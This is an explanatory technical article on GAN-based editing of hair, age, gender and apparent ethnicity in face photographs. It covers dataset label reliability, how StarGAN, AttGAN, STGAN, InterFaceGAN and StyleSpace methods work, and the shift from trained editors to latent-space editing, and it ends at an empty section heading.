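# Editing Hair, Age, Gender and Ethnicity in Face Images: Methods, Trade-offs and Misuse

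## What is attribute editing, and how does it differ from other deepfakes?

Facial attribute editing, also called facial attribute manipulation, uses a generative model to change a visible trait of a person in a photograph, such as hair colour or apparent age, while keeping the person recognisable. An attribute is a trait that people can name and sort into classes. *GAN-based Facial Attribute Manipulation*, a survey by Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), includes among these attributes hair, accessories such as eyeglasses, and soft biometrics, which are traits like age, gender and race that describe a person without being unique to that person. Faces in the same class can still look quite different, so a request such as "add bangs" has many correct results. An edit should change only its target attributes and leave all the others, called non-target attributes, as they were.

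### One portrait, four kinds of deepfake

The word "deepfake" combines "deep learning" and "fake" and dates from 2017. In the narrow sense described in *Generating and Detecting Various Types of Fake Image and Audio Content* (Dehghani and Saberi, 2025), it means a forged face. In a broader sense it covers any AI-generated content, and a statute may define it differently again. *Deepfake Generation and Detection* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the methods into four main families. The table applies each family to the same picture, a studio portrait of a woman of about thirty with long black hair, facing the camera with her mouth closed.

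| Family | Extra input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Face swapping | A photograph of another woman | The other woman's face in the same portrait, with the original expression and skin tone |
| Face reenactment | A video of an actor who turns and laughs | A video of the woman in the portrait turning and laughing |
| Talking-face generation | A sound recording or a text | A video of her speaking the words, with matching lip movements |
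| Attribute editing | The request "blond hair" or "age 70" | The same woman as a blonde, or at seventy |

Pei and colleagues write all four with one formula:

I_o = φ_G(I_t, C)

Here I_t is the target portrait, φ_G is the generating network, I_o is the output, and C is the condition, the extra input that specifies what to produce. The families differ mainly in what C contains, and they overlap somewhat. Pei and colleagues list expression among the attributes, so a smile can come from attribute editing or from reenactment. The condition might be just the label "smiling" in attribute editing, while in reenactment it is a recording of someone else's smile, with its own shape and timing.

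Attribute editing changes a trait and keeps the person's identity, whereas face swapping replaces the identity and keeps traits such as skin tone. This distinction requires that identity not count as an attribute, and the survey by Liu and colleagues explicitly excludes it because an attribute must be interpretable and categorical. "Blond" qualifies because it describes millions of faces and a stranger can check it by looking, but an identity describes only one person and so is not a category. The survey also leaves out sharpening a blurred picture and turning a photograph into a cartoon, because sharpness and artistic style are properties of the picture, not the face.

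In a neural network, identity and attributes are harder to separate. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, trained a network to tell about eight thousand people apart, using about twenty photographs of each and no attribute labels. For individual units in the network's top layer, they grouped face images by how strongly the unit responded and averaged the images in each group. The average faces changed smoothly in ways a viewer could name, such as gender for one unit and race for another. The top layer was comparatively poor at predicting expressions, hats and sunglasses. Editing gender, age or ethnicity therefore seems to alter part of what a recognition system uses to identify someone, while adding a hat should reduce the likeness much less.

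### How the models work

Two kinds of generative model dominate the research. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks. The generator G turns a list of numbers z, the latent code, into an image. The discriminator D takes an image and outputs the probability that it is a real photograph. Training alternates between the two networks under a single objective:

min_G max_D  E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

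In this expression, x is a real photograph and E is an average over many examples. Updates to the discriminator increase the sum by moving D closer to 1 for photographs and closer to 0 for generated images. Updates to the generator decrease the sum by making D score its images closer to 1. Each network's improvement makes the other's task harder, so the images become more realistic. This objective doesn't control attributes such as blond hair or old age. A conditional GAN adds that control by feeding the condition to both networks along with their usual input.

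A diffusion model makes an image by starting from something close to random noise and removing the noise in many steps. It learns to do this by training on real images that have been gradually corrupted with noise. Many current systems are latent diffusion models, which run these steps on a compressed version of the image and so need less computation.

A latent code is easiest to understand in an autoencoder, an older design that Dehghani and Saberi describe. Its encoder compresses an image through a narrow layer into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and its decoder rebuilds the image from that list. Training reduces the difference between the original and the copy. Because the list is far shorter than the image, it can hold only the most useful information about the face. Many editing methods find a latent code for the portrait, alter it, and generate a new image from the result.

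Researchers usually check separately whether the new image shows what the user asked for, using two other networks. A classifier predicts whether an image has an attribute, for instance by giving the probability that the hair is blond. A face recognition system converts each face into a list of numbers, called a face embedding, and compares two embeddings to decide whether two images show the same person. Training makes the embeddings of the same person more similar. The network in the CelebA paper by Liu and colleagues, for example, was trained with a penalty equal to the squared distance between its embeddings of two photographs of one person. Researchers usually measure identity preservation by the similarity between the embeddings of a portrait and its edited version.

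### The training photographs

That 2014 paper also introduced CelebA, which became the most widely used large dataset in GAN-based attribute editing. It holds 202,599 images of 10,177 celebrities, and each image has 40 yes-or-no labels. The University of Central Florida's page on the dataset, *CelebA*, lists the image size as 178 by 218 pixels and includes a request to use the dataset only for non-commercial research. CelebA-HQ is a selection of 30,000 CelebA images, enhanced and cropped to 1024 by 1024 pixels, with the same labels. Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ) contains 70,000 faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr at the same resolution, with a wide range of ages, ethnicities and backgrounds.

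Ten of CelebA's labels concern hair, including "Black_Hair", "Wavy_Hair", "Bald" and "Bangs". Others include "Male", "Young", "Attractive" and "Blurry", which describes the picture more than the face. The yes-or-no format limits what a model can learn from the labels. Female and old faces are marked only by the absence of "Male" and "Young", and no label gives an age in years. No label records ethnicity either; the closest is "Pale_Skin", which describes only skin colour.

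The CelebA paper attributes the labels to "a professional labeling company" but doesn't explain how the company's staff chose them. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, tested how repeatable such decisions are. Two annotators independently labelled 1,000 random CelebA images for all 40 attributes. The team also used a face embedding to find pairs of images of the same person with a similarity of at least 0.9, then discarded near-duplicates by eye, which left 5,068 pairs. Both images in each pair should have identical labels.

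| Label | Disagreements between annotators (of 1,000 images) | Duplicate pairs with contradictory labels (of 5,068) | Inconsistency (0 = none, 1 = random) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 23 | 12 | 0.005 |
| Gray_Hair | 37 | 49 | 0.096 |
| Blond_Hair | 101 | 112 | 0.083 |
| Young | 169 | 190 | 0.097 |
| Black_Hair | 232 | 270 | 0.144 |
| Pale_Skin | 237 | 144 | 0.308 |

The last column divides the number of contradictions by the number that random labelling would produce, which matters most for rare labels. Only about 5% of the duplicate images are labelled "Pale_Skin", so assigning the label at random at that rate would produce roughly 468 contradictory pairs. The actual number was 144, nearly a third of that. The annotators reached 95% agreement on only 12 of the 40 attributes. For high cheekbones, they disagreed on 512 of 1,000 images, no better than random guessing.

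Some of CelebA's labels were wrong even for attributes on which annotators agreed. Wu and colleagues had two people re-examine at least 500 images for each value of the 12 most consistent attributes and settle their differences. By this consensus, 43% of the images labelled "Bald" and 17% of those labelled "Gray_Hair" were mislabelled. The team could only guess at the cause, but suspects vague definitions. A generator that learns baldness from CelebA therefore learns partly from images of people whom careful annotators would not call bald.

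### Perceived and actual traits

"Male" is the most consistent label in the table, but this shows only that annotators interpreted the same visual cues in the same way. They didn't know how the people in the photographs describe themselves. Some later datasets reflect this limit in their categories. In *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (2021), annotators labelled perceived gender presentation as "predominantly feminine", "predominantly masculine" or "unknown", and perceived age as young, middle, older or unknown. The paper reserves the term gender identity for cases where people can report their own. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), which labels people in a large set of web images, warns that systems relying on perceived gender can misgender people. It adds that visual cues are generally inadequate for recognising non-binary gender. In FACET,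 another human-annotated dataset, fewer than 1% of the perceived-gender labels are "nonbinary".

A person has a true age, but a photograph does not record it, and people can look much younger than they are. Ethnicity is even less settled, because the categories themselves shift. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey, notes that race labels made from photographs capture the race an annotator perceives, and that the documentation of face datasets hardly ever explains the choice of categories. In *One Label, One Billion Faces* (2021), Khan and Fu trained a classifier on each of four datasets that nominally share the categories Black, White, East Asian and South Asian, then had all the classifiers label the same faces. The classifiers agreed strongly about some people and disagreed about others, in a pattern that followed stereotypes. For people whom a dataset's annotators had labelled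 White, the classifiers were most likely to agree if the person was blond. Khan and Fu conclude that each dataset encodes a largely distinct racial system under the same four names.

An edit "to male" or "to East Asian" moves a picture toward what the annotators of a particular dataset tended to label that way. It has no bearing on the person's actual gender or ancestry, so the accurate terms for what changes are apparent age, apparent ethnicity and gender presentation.

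### From average faces to general editors

Research on changing facial attributes goes back to the 1990s, when it relied on models of the face that needed a good deal of specialist knowledge and gave results of low visual quality. The public could try an early version in 2005, when the University of St Andrews in Scotland put its Face Transformer online as part of a project called Face of the Future. West (2007), in *Changing the face of science*, explained the procedure. The team marked around 160 feature points on each photograph in a group, for instance elderly white men, and used the points to divide every face into triangles. The software described a location P inside a triangle by how far it lay along two of the sides:

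P = λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂

When the corners of a triangle moved, everything inside could move with them. The software warped all the faces in the group to their average shape and blended them into one average face, called the prototype.

A visitor uploaded a portrait, stated their age and ethnicity, and marked the eyes and mouth. The software then moved the features toward those of the chosen prototype and shifted the colouring to match. To mix n% of one image with 100 − n% of another, it placed each feature point n% of the way between the two and blended the colours in the same proportion. Each step toward the average older face therefore increased accuracy but removed some of the visitor's likeness, until none remained at 100%.

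FaceApp, which the Russian startup Wireless Lab released in January 2017, used neural networks for the same purpose. According to NVIDIA's *This AI Selfie Transformation App Can Even Make Mona Lisa Smile*, a post by the maker of the chips involved, a small self-funded group built the app in eight months. It could add a smile, change a person's apparent gender or make a face look younger. Its founder, Yaroslav Goncharov, said that FaceApp changed a picture's content but kept its photographic style, unlike Prisma, an app that redrew photographs in artistic styles without changing their content. Kaufman (2017), in *FaceApp Uses Neural Networks to Alter Age, Gender in Photos*, reported that the early version gave unconvincing results for large faces, beards and people not looking straight at the camera. That same year the company withdrew a filter that lightened skin and a set of ethnicity filters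 after public criticism. A second wave of downloads in July 2019 put the app at the top of the charts at times. Wirth (2022), in *Inter|Face Experiments*, argues that "filter" is the wrong word for such edits, because the software transfers features learned from other people's faces rather than only adjusting the existing pixels.

Since then, face editing has become one function of general image models that take a photograph and a written request. Google DeepMind offers one called *Nano Banana*, and OpenAI released two new versions of its own within two months in autumn 2026. OpenAI says in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) that the model better preserves the subjects in reference photographs and edits more reliably over several turns. *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports usage of 4 billion images a week, counting pictures of every kind. Users of these models can describe an edit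 in any sentence instead of choosing from 40 labels or tapping a preset button.

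## How does a network learn to change an attribute without before-and-after photographs?

The simplest way to teach a network to change hair colour would be to show it pairs of photographs of the same person at the same moment, one with black hair and one with blond, and train it to reduce the difference between its output and the second photograph. No dataset contains such pairs. A photographer could, at some expense, photograph many people with and without glasses, but Lample, Zeghidour and colleagues (2017) point out in *Fader Networks* that nobody can photograph the same person as a male and as a female. Researchers instead had CelebA's unrelated photographs and their yes-or-no labels.

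A conditional GAN can learn to make a woman's hair blonde without a photograph of her as a blonde. During training, a discriminator learns to tell whether an edited picture resembles real photographs of blondes in general. This comparison trains the network to change the hair, but training also needs some way to keep the rest of the picture the same. Systems built from 2016 onwards differ mostly in how they do this.

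All of them represent the labels as a list of numbers, called the attribute vector, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The table uses four labels and the studio portrait from the previous section as an example, with a request to make the woman's black hair blond.

| | Black hair | Blond hair | Male | Young |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source vector (the portrait as it is) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Target vector (the portrait as requested) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
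| Difference vector (target minus source) | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

Changing black hair to blond requires changing two numbers, because CelebA has separate labels for black and blond hair. With only "blond" set to 1, the labels would describe hair that is both black and blond. The zero under "Male" means female.

### One training step of StarGAN

*StarGAN* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) trained one generator to make all of its attribute changes. Earlier systems such as CycleGAN learned a fixed translation between two groups of images, for instance from black hair to blond. Covering k groups that way requires k(k − 1) generators, or twelve for four groups. StarGAN's generator G takes a photograph x and a target vector c and outputs the edited image G(x, c). Each number in the vector is expanded into a uniform layer the size of the photograph and stacked with the red, green and blue layers, so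 with four labels the generator's input has seven layers.

The discriminator also serves as an attribute classifier. It outputs D_src(x), the probability that the image x is a real photograph, and D_cls(c | x), the probability that x has the attribute labels c.

A training step starts with 16 photographs, their own label vectors c′ and a randomly chosen target vector c for each. Suppose that one of the photographs is the studio portrait and that its target vector happens to be the one in the table. The generator produces a blond version. An update to the discriminator then raises D_src for the portrait and lowers it for the blond version. The same update trains the classifier, using only the real photograph and its labels from the dataset:

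L_cls^r = E[−log D_cls(c′ | x)]

This penalty is about 0.1 when the classifier gives the correct labels a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 when the probability is 0.1. Training updates the discriminator five times for each update to the generator, which has three losses of its own.

**The adversarial loss** is the GAN objective from the previous section, with an edited photograph in place of an image made from noise:

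L_adv = E[log D_src(x)] + E[log(1 − D_src(G(x, c)))]

This loss prevents smears, noise and impossible anatomy. For training, the team replaced the probabilities with a realism score on an open-ended scale. To make training more stable, they added a penalty, with weight 10, that controls how steeply the score changes between real and generated images.

**The attribute classification loss** applies the classifier to the edited image and the target labels:

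L_cls^f = E[−log D_cls(c | G(x, c))]

The attribute classification loss prevents the generator from returning the portrait unchanged. An untouched photograph is realistic and has lost no detail, so the adversarial and reconstruction losses would not penalize it.

**The cycle reconstruction loss** runs the generator twice, first from black hair to blond and then back again with the original labels:

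L_rec = E[‖x − G(G(x, c), c′)‖₁]

The double bars with the small 1 stand for the sum of the absolute differences between pixel values. Without this loss, the generator could turn every portrait into the same realistic picture of a blond stranger. Because no network could recover the original woman from that picture, the loss forces the edited image to retain her face, her pose and the background.

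Training minimises one weighted sum for each network:

L_D = −L_adv + λ_cls L_cls^r

L_G = L_adv + λ_cls L_cls^f + λ_rec L_rec

The weights are λ_cls = 1 and λ_rec = 10. None of the loss terms compares the portrait directly with its edited version. If the generator also changes the woman's lipstick, the reconstruction loss stays low as long as the generator restores it when converting the image back. The classifier also learns what "blond" means from CelebA's labels, including the wrong ones.

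Training StarGAN took about a day on one graphics processor, with images of 128 by 128 pixels. In a survey, 146 crowd workers then chose the best of four methods' results, judging realism, the quality of the change and how well each result preserved the person's identity. StarGAN received 66.2% of the votes for hair colour and 70.6% for ageing. Its lead was much smaller for gender, with 39.1% against 31.4% for DIAT, an older method that needs a separate model for each change.

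In a further experiment, the team trained StarGAN on both CelebA and a dataset of labelled facial expressions, with an added input that specifies which dataset's labels apply. When they requested an expression but set this input to CelebA, the expression didn't appear and the face looked older. All the CelebA labels were zero, which still specifies a particular kind of face, because zero for "Young" means old.

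### Editing through a code: IcGAN and Fader Networks

StarGAN works on the photograph directly, whereas two slightly earlier designs first compressed it into a latent code. *Invertible Conditional GANs for image editing* (Perarnau, van de Weijer and colleagues, 2016) starts with a conditional GAN that generates faces from 100 random numbers, z, and an attribute vector, y. Once trained, the GAN uses y for the labelled attributes and z for everything else, such as pose, lighting and background. Changing y while keeping z fixed therefore edits a generated face, but the generator has no input for a photograph.

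Their system, IcGAN, adds two encoders that estimate z and y from a picture. The z encoder learns from generated images, since the generator can produce any number of them from known values of z. The team trained the y encoder on real photographs and their labels because the generated images were noisier. To edit a portrait, IcGAN estimates z and y, changes the labels in y and generates a new picture.

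The hundred numbers in z are too few to reproduce a particular face, and the z encoder was trained by comparing codes, not pictures. The 64-by-64-pixel results kept the general look of a face but lost details such as the exact position of the eyes and hair. When a hand covered part of a face, the reconstruction replaced the hand with more face. Moustaches often failed to appear on women, which Perarnau and colleagues interpreted as a sign that the generator handles unusual combinations of attributes poorly.

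Lample and colleagues trained the encoder and the decoder together, so that the code would hold enough detail to rebuild the photograph. This creates a different problem. If the code already records that the hair is black, the decoder can rebuild the portrait without using the labels, and changing a label later has no effect. Fader Networks solve this by removing the attribute from the code. A third network learns to predict the labels from the code, while the encoder learns to produce codes from which that prediction fails. The encoder and decoder minimise

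L = ‖Dec(Enc(x), y) − x‖² − λ log P(1 − y | Enc(x))

The first term is the squared difference between the photograph and its reconstruction. P is the probability that the third network assigns to the wrong labels, 1 − y, so the second term gets smaller as that network's predictions get worse. Once the code holds no information about hair colour, the decoder has to rely on the label, so switching the label changes the hair colour.

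If the weight λ is large, the code loses too much information and the pictures become blurry, while a small λ means that changing a label does little. The team had to start λ at zero and raise it gradually to 0.0001 over 500,000 training steps. After training on labels of zero and one, the decoder also accepted values in between, so a user could adjust an attribute like a fader on a mixing desk, hence the name Fader Networks.

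Crowd workers viewed real photographs and images from Fader Networks and IcGAN, all at 64 by 64 pixels, and judged whether each was a real photograph. When the systems rebuilt a face without changing it, workers accepted 75% to 88% of the Fader Networks images and 15% to 23% of IcGAN's, depending on the attribute under test. They accepted about 90% of the real photographs. Workers accepted edited images less often. After Fader Networks added or removed a smile, they identified the new expression correctly 97.1% of the time but accepted only 31.4% of the images as real.

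### Reconstruction under the original labels: AttGAN

In *AttGAN*, published independently five days after StarGAN, He, Zuo and colleagues (2017) objected to removing attributes from the code. Age, gender and hair are closely tied to the rest of a face, so removing them from the code also removes other information and makes the pictures over-smooth or distorted. AttGAN places no restriction on the code. As in StarGAN, a classifier checks the finished picture for the requested labels and a discriminator checks its realism.

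The difference from StarGAN lies in the reconstruction loss. AttGAN makes no round trip. It decodes the portrait's code a second time with the original labels, a, and compares the result with the photograph:

L_rec = E[‖x − Dec(Enc(x), a)‖₁]

He et al. weighted the reconstruction loss by 100, the classification loss by 10 and the adversarial loss by 1 to bring the three values to a similar size. The weights therefore don't mean that reconstruction matters a hundred times as much as realism.

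The reconstruction loss rewards accurate detail only when the labels stay the same, yet the system also has to preserve the background when it turns the hair blond. He and colleagues suggest that the ability to preserve detail carries over from reconstruction to editing because the two tasks are very similar and use the same network. Their results give this some support. AttGAN matched StarGAN in producing the requested attributes and changed other attributes slightly more, but its pictures looked more natural to the team. It could also add a moustache to a woman's face without making her look male, although the training photographs contained few such faces or none.

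### Only the difference: STGAN

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *STGAN*, gave AttGAN and StarGAN target vectors identical to the source vectors, so a perfect editor would have returned the photograph unchanged. Blond hair became blonder, and the systems sometimes altered the length of a woman's hair. This happens because the target vector in the table, (0, 1, 0, 1), is the same whether the hair is black or already blond, and its zero under "Male" can lead the system to make the face more feminine.

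STGAN's generator receives the difference vector instead, which is (−1, +1, 0, 0) for the black-haired portrait. Minus one means remove, plus one means add and zero means leave alone. A woman who is already a young blonde gets (0, 0, 0, 0), and the reconstruction loss trains the generator to return her photograph as it was:

L_rec = ‖x − G(x, 0)‖₁

This is also easier for users, who can name the change they want without describing the rest of the face.

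STGAN also changes how fine detail reaches the decoder. An encoder loses detail as it compresses a picture, so many networks have skip connections, which carry detail from the encoder's layers straight to the decoder's. Liu and colleagues tested AttGAN with different numbers of these connections, using peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) to measure how closely its reconstructions matched the originals. PSNR, which is higher for closer matches, rose from 22.7 decibels with no skip connections to 29.7 with connections at every level, but the version with connections at every level was markedly worse at changing attributes. STGAN therefore puts a filter, called a selective transfer unit, on each connection, which uses the difference vector to select and modify the details that pass through.

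The table compares the five designs when the labels stay the same and the output should equal the input. The PSNR values come from the STGAN paper.

| System | What the generator or decoder receives | What preserves the rest of the face | PSNR with no change requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| IcGAN (2016) | Short code, target labels | Encoders trained afterwards | 15.28 |
| Fader Networks (2017) | Code without the attribute, target labels | Reconstruction under original labels | 30.62 |
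| StarGAN (2017) | Photograph, target labels | Round trip | 22.80 |
| AttGAN (2017) | Unrestricted code, target labels | Reconstruction under original labels | 24.07 |
| STGAN (2019) | Photograph, difference vector | Reconstruction with a zero vector | 31.67 |

The comparison is slightly uneven because Fader Networks used a separate model for each attribute, while the other systems each handled all 13 with a single model. STGAN is also trained to reproduce a photograph when given that photograph's own labels, which StarGAN's losses never directly require. Another experiment gives better evidence for the difference vector. The team retrained AttGAN and StarGAN with difference vectors and left their designs otherwise unchanged. Both became generally more accurate at changing attributes, though their image quality remained poor.

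### From one standard blonde to many

In all these systems, the generator is a fixed function, so the same portrait with the same labels always gives the same picture. No reconstruction loss can remove this limitation. "Blond" covers everything from platinum to dark honey, and a zero under "Young" covers every older face in CelebA, but only one version has to pass the classifier and the discriminator, so the user gets one standard blonde or one standard old face. Fader Networks and AttGAN accept intermediate label values, but these only make the change weaker or stronger and don't offer a different kind of blond hair or old face.

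He and colleagues called yes-or-no labels "stiff" and gave AttGAN an extra input for each attribute to select among a few styles. They trained another network to predict the chosen style from the finished picture, which made the styles visibly different. The system learned to produce bangs swept to the left, to the right and down the middle without any labels for these styles.

*StarGAN v2* (Choi, Uh and colleagues, 2019) replaced the label with a style code, a list of numbers that describes one version of an attribute. A mapping network can turn random noise into a code, so each new draw gives another version. Alternatively, a style encoder can extract a code from a reference photograph, so a user can request a particular person's hair. Both networks have a separate output for each category. In the experiments on faces, the only categories were male and female, and the system had to learn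 hairstyle, make-up and beards as styles without labels.

Two additional losses keep the style codes from becoming meaningless. For a photograph x and a style code s, the style reconstruction loss is

L_sty = E[‖s − StyleEnc(G(x, s))‖₁]

It requires the style encoder to recover the code from the edited image, so the generator cannot ignore it. The diversity term is the pixel difference between two edits of the same photograph with different codes:

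L_ds = E[‖G(x, s₁) − G(x, s₂)‖₁]

Training increases this term, which makes the two results differ more. A round trip like StarGAN's preserves the pose and other features that don't depend on the category.

The team measured realism by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, with lower scores being better. They measured variety by LPIPS, an estimate of how different two images look, with higher scores meaning more variety. Feeding random noise directly into the generator gave an FID of 32.3 and an LPIPS of 0.312. Converting the noise into style codes for each category improved these scores to 17.1 and 0.405, and adding the diversity term improved them further to 13.7 and 0.452.

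A StarGAN v2 code describes a whole look, so a reference photograph chosen for its hair can also transfer its make-up, beard and apparent age. VecGAN++, which Dalva, Pehlivan and colleagues (2023), in *Face Attribute Editing with Disentangled Latent Vectors*, describe, reduces the style of each attribute to a single number. The system learns one semantic direction per attribute, meaning a direction in the space of latent codes along which that attribute changes. If e is the portrait's latent code and A is the direction for hair colour, the edited code is

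e′ = e + (α_t − α_s) A

Here α_s is the portrait's current position along the direction, which the system calculates from e, and α_t is the target position, which comes from random noise or a reference photograph. If black hair lies at 0.1, brown at 0.5 and a certain blond at 0.9, a black-haired portrait moves by 0.8 to reach that blond and a brown-haired one by 0.4. The difference between the two positions plays the same role as STGAN's difference vector, but it uses a continuous scale instead of −1, 0 and +1, and the system measures the starting point from the picture instead of taking it from a label. To protect the other attributes, one loss keeps the directions at right angles to each other and another penalises any movement along directions that the edit should not affect.

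When Dalva and colleagues arranged photographs by their position on the hair scale, the hair color ran from black through brown to blond, with some errors. A single number suits attributes that vary by degree, such as shade or the width of a smile, but it represents differences in kind less well, such as sunglasses versus reading glasses.

*SDGAN*, presented by Huang, Luo and colleagues at a conference in 2024, returned to longer style codes but gave each attribute its own. To change bangs, the system takes the code for bangs from noise or a reference photograph and the codes for hair colour and eyeglasses from the portrait itself. Each attribute also has its own editing module and a mask that limits where in the picture that module acts. The masks add up to one at every point, and one of them marks the area that belongs to no attribute, where the original features pass through unchanged.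 In tests on adding and removing bangs and eyeglasses with random styles, a separate classifier found the requested result in an average of 95.5% of SDGAN's images, compared with 89.5% for HiSD, the earlier system whose style networks SDGAN largely adopts. Bangs and eyeglasses are well suited to masks because they occupy a definite part of the face.

### What current systems have kept

The label-driven systems are now mainly of historical interest, but many of their components remain in use. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), a survey, presents the original StarGAN as a step towards style codes, limited to local changes and one fixed result per category. In *AttDiff-GAN* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a diffusion model generates the final picture, but the part that changes the attribute still learns from CelebA-HQ's yes-or-no labels through adversarial, classification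 and reconstruction losses. It performed worse without any one of these losses, which now apply to features inside the network instead of pixels. The reconstruction loss combines StarGAN's round trip with AttGAN's requirement that a face keep its features when its own style is reapplied. The style codes still come from either noise or a reference photograph.

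## How can a face be edited inside a generator that is already trained?

StarGAN and similar methods each train a new network to make the edits. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, this approach scales poorly to images of 1024 by 1024 pixels because training takes too much computation. By 2019, however, GANs could generate sharp faces of that size from random numbers, although they didn't take a photograph or label as input. Another way to edit a portrait is to leave such a generator unchanged and alter only the latent code that goes into it.

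The first step, inversion, finds a code from which the generator reproduces the portrait. The software then moves this code in a direction that corresponds to the attribute being edited. Researchers need to find each attribute's direction only once and can then use it for any face.

### Finding a code for the photograph

One way to invert a photograph x is by trial and error. The software starts with some code z, generates the picture G(z), compares it with the photograph, and adjusts the numbers in z to make the difference smaller. It repeats this many times while the generator itself stays fixed:

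z* = argmin_z ‖x − G(z)‖²

The alternative is to train an encoder that estimates the code in a single pass, as IcGAN did. *InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tried both methods on real portraits. Optimising the code took around three minutes per image and the encoder took less than a tenth of a second, but the optimised codes preserved more of the person's identity and facial detail.

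Inversion can fail when a face differs too much from the ones the generator learned from. In an earlier paper on the same method, *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) inverted photographs into PGGAN, a generator trained on CelebA-HQ. Neither inversion technique gave a good likeness, and the generator tended to produce Western faces even when the person in the photograph was what the paper calls an "Easterner". Inversion can therefore change a person's apparent ethnicity before any edit is made. The results with StyleGAN, a newer generator, were much better.

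### Finding a direction and moving along it

InterFaceGAN needs many codes with known attributes. Shen and colleagues generated 500,000 faces from random codes, so they knew the code behind each face. They used a classifier trained on CelebA's labels to score each face for age, gender, smiling and eyeglasses, and also estimated which way the head was turned. For each attribute, they kept the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces, because the classifier was unreliable on ambiguous cases such as middle-aged people.

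They trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points with a flat boundary, on 70% of these codes. Each code has 512 numbers, so the boundary is a hyperplane, the equivalent of a line in two dimensions or a plane in three. For age, codes for young faces are on one side and codes for old faces are on the other. The semantic direction is the hyperplane's normal n, a vector of length 1 that is at right angles to the hyperplane and points to the "old" side.

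The method assumes that the attribute score f grows in proportion to the code's distance from the plane:

f(G(z)) = λ nᵀz

Here nᵀz is the distance, which is negative on the "young" side, and λ is a constant that says how quickly the score changes with distance. The edit is

z′ = z + αn

Because n has length 1, this changes the distance by α and the score by λα. The face looks older if α is positive and younger if it is negative.

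As a two-dimensional example, let n = (0.6, 0.8), z = (1, 0) and λ = 1. The initial score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6, so the code lies slightly on the "old" side. With α = 2, the code becomes (1 + 1.2, 0 + 1.6) = (2.2, 1.6), and the score rises to 0.6 × 2.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2.6.

| α | Code z + αn | Attribute score | Position along the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | (−0.2, −1.6) | −1.4 | 0.8 |
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
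| 2 | (2.2, 1.6) | 2.6 | 0.8 |

The last column gives the code's position along the direction (0.8, −0.6), parallel to the boundary. The edit doesn't change this position. The real space has 511 such directions, and ideally they would contain everything about the face except its age.

Shen and colleagues checked the assumption on PGGAN. On the 30% of high-confidence codes they had held back, the planes separated the two classes with 95.6% to 100% accuracy. On the other 480,000 faces, accuracy ranged from 75.3% for age to 90.3% for head pose, although some of these errors probably came from the classifier that supplied the labels. Moving a code also changed the face gradually, even though the support vector machine had been trained on only two classes.

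Moving a code along a straight line works only over a limited distance. PGGAN's codes come from a normal distribution, and fewer than one in a million lies more than 5 units from any given plane. When the team moved codes farther than that along the gender direction, the pictures no longer looked like the same person.

Directions for different attributes can also overlap. The cosine similarity of two directions is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they are the same. In PGGAN it was 0.49 for age and gender, so some faces became more masculine when edited to look older. It was 0.52 for gender and eyeglasses. These attributes are also correlated in CelebA-HQ, where older men are more likely to wear glasses. Subtracting one direction from another can reduce the overlap.

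Edited faces can also serve as training data. For each attribute, Shen and colleagues generated 10,000 pairs of synthetic faces, one before and one after an edit, which photography cannot provide. They used these pairs to train a network that edits photographs directly, without inversion. The network worked for gender and eyeglasses and preserved identity better than encoder-based inversion, but it was worse at smiles, which require the lips to move.

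### StyleGAN's four latent spaces

A face can be edited in any of four spaces in StyleGAN. The random input, z, is a list of 512 numbers in the space Z. A mapping network converts z into another list of 512 numbers, w, in the space W. The generator then builds the picture in 18 layers, from coarse to fine, and each layer receives a copy of w. Each layer converts its copy into style parameters, which control the strength of its channels (the separate feature maps it computes). These parameters form the space S, or StyleSpace. If each layer can receive a different w, the combined inputs form the fourth space, W+.

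In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) measured how well the spaces separate attributes. Their disentanglement score is 1 if every number in the code affects at most one attribute. The two tests used different sets of images, so the scores are comparable only within a column.

| Space | What the code contains | Numbers in the code | Disentanglement, test 1 | Disentanglement, test 2 |
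|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | The random input | 512 | 0.31 | – |
| W | One w for all layers | 512 | 0.54 | – |
| W+ | A separate w for each layer | 9,216 | – | 0.54 |
| S | One number per channel | 9,088 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

Codes in Z have to follow a normal distribution, although attributes in real photographs often don't. W has no such restriction, so the mapping network can arrange the codes to fit the data. Edits in W therefore preserve likeness better. When Shen and colleagues edited age, the average distance between the face embeddings of the original and edited pictures was 0.47 in Z and 0.28 in W, where 0 means no change.

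With W+, an edit can be confined to certain layers. Shen and colleagues found that gender depends mainly on two of the 18 layers. Moving the code in those two raised the gender score by 0.44, while moving it in all 18 raised it by 0.45. Age was spread over six layers. The last ten layers, which mainly affect texture and colour, had almost no influence on any of the five attributes.

In S, a single number can sometimes control an attribute. To find it, Wu and colleagues took a set of faces with the attribute and calculated for every channel u

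θ_u = |μ_u| / σ_u

where μ_u is the average amount by which these faces deviate from the average generated face, and σ_u is how much the deviation varies among them. A high value marks a channel in which all the examples differ from the average in the same way. For the three attributes they tested this way, 10 to 30 examples usually sufficed, whereas InterFaceGAN uses around 20,000 faces. They found at least one controlling channel for 16 of 26 attributes, including gender and grey hair. Making hair grey through its channel left the skin alone, while the InterFaceGAN direction added wrinkles. There was no such channel for "Young", which affects too much of the face at once.

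### Why closer copies are harder to edit

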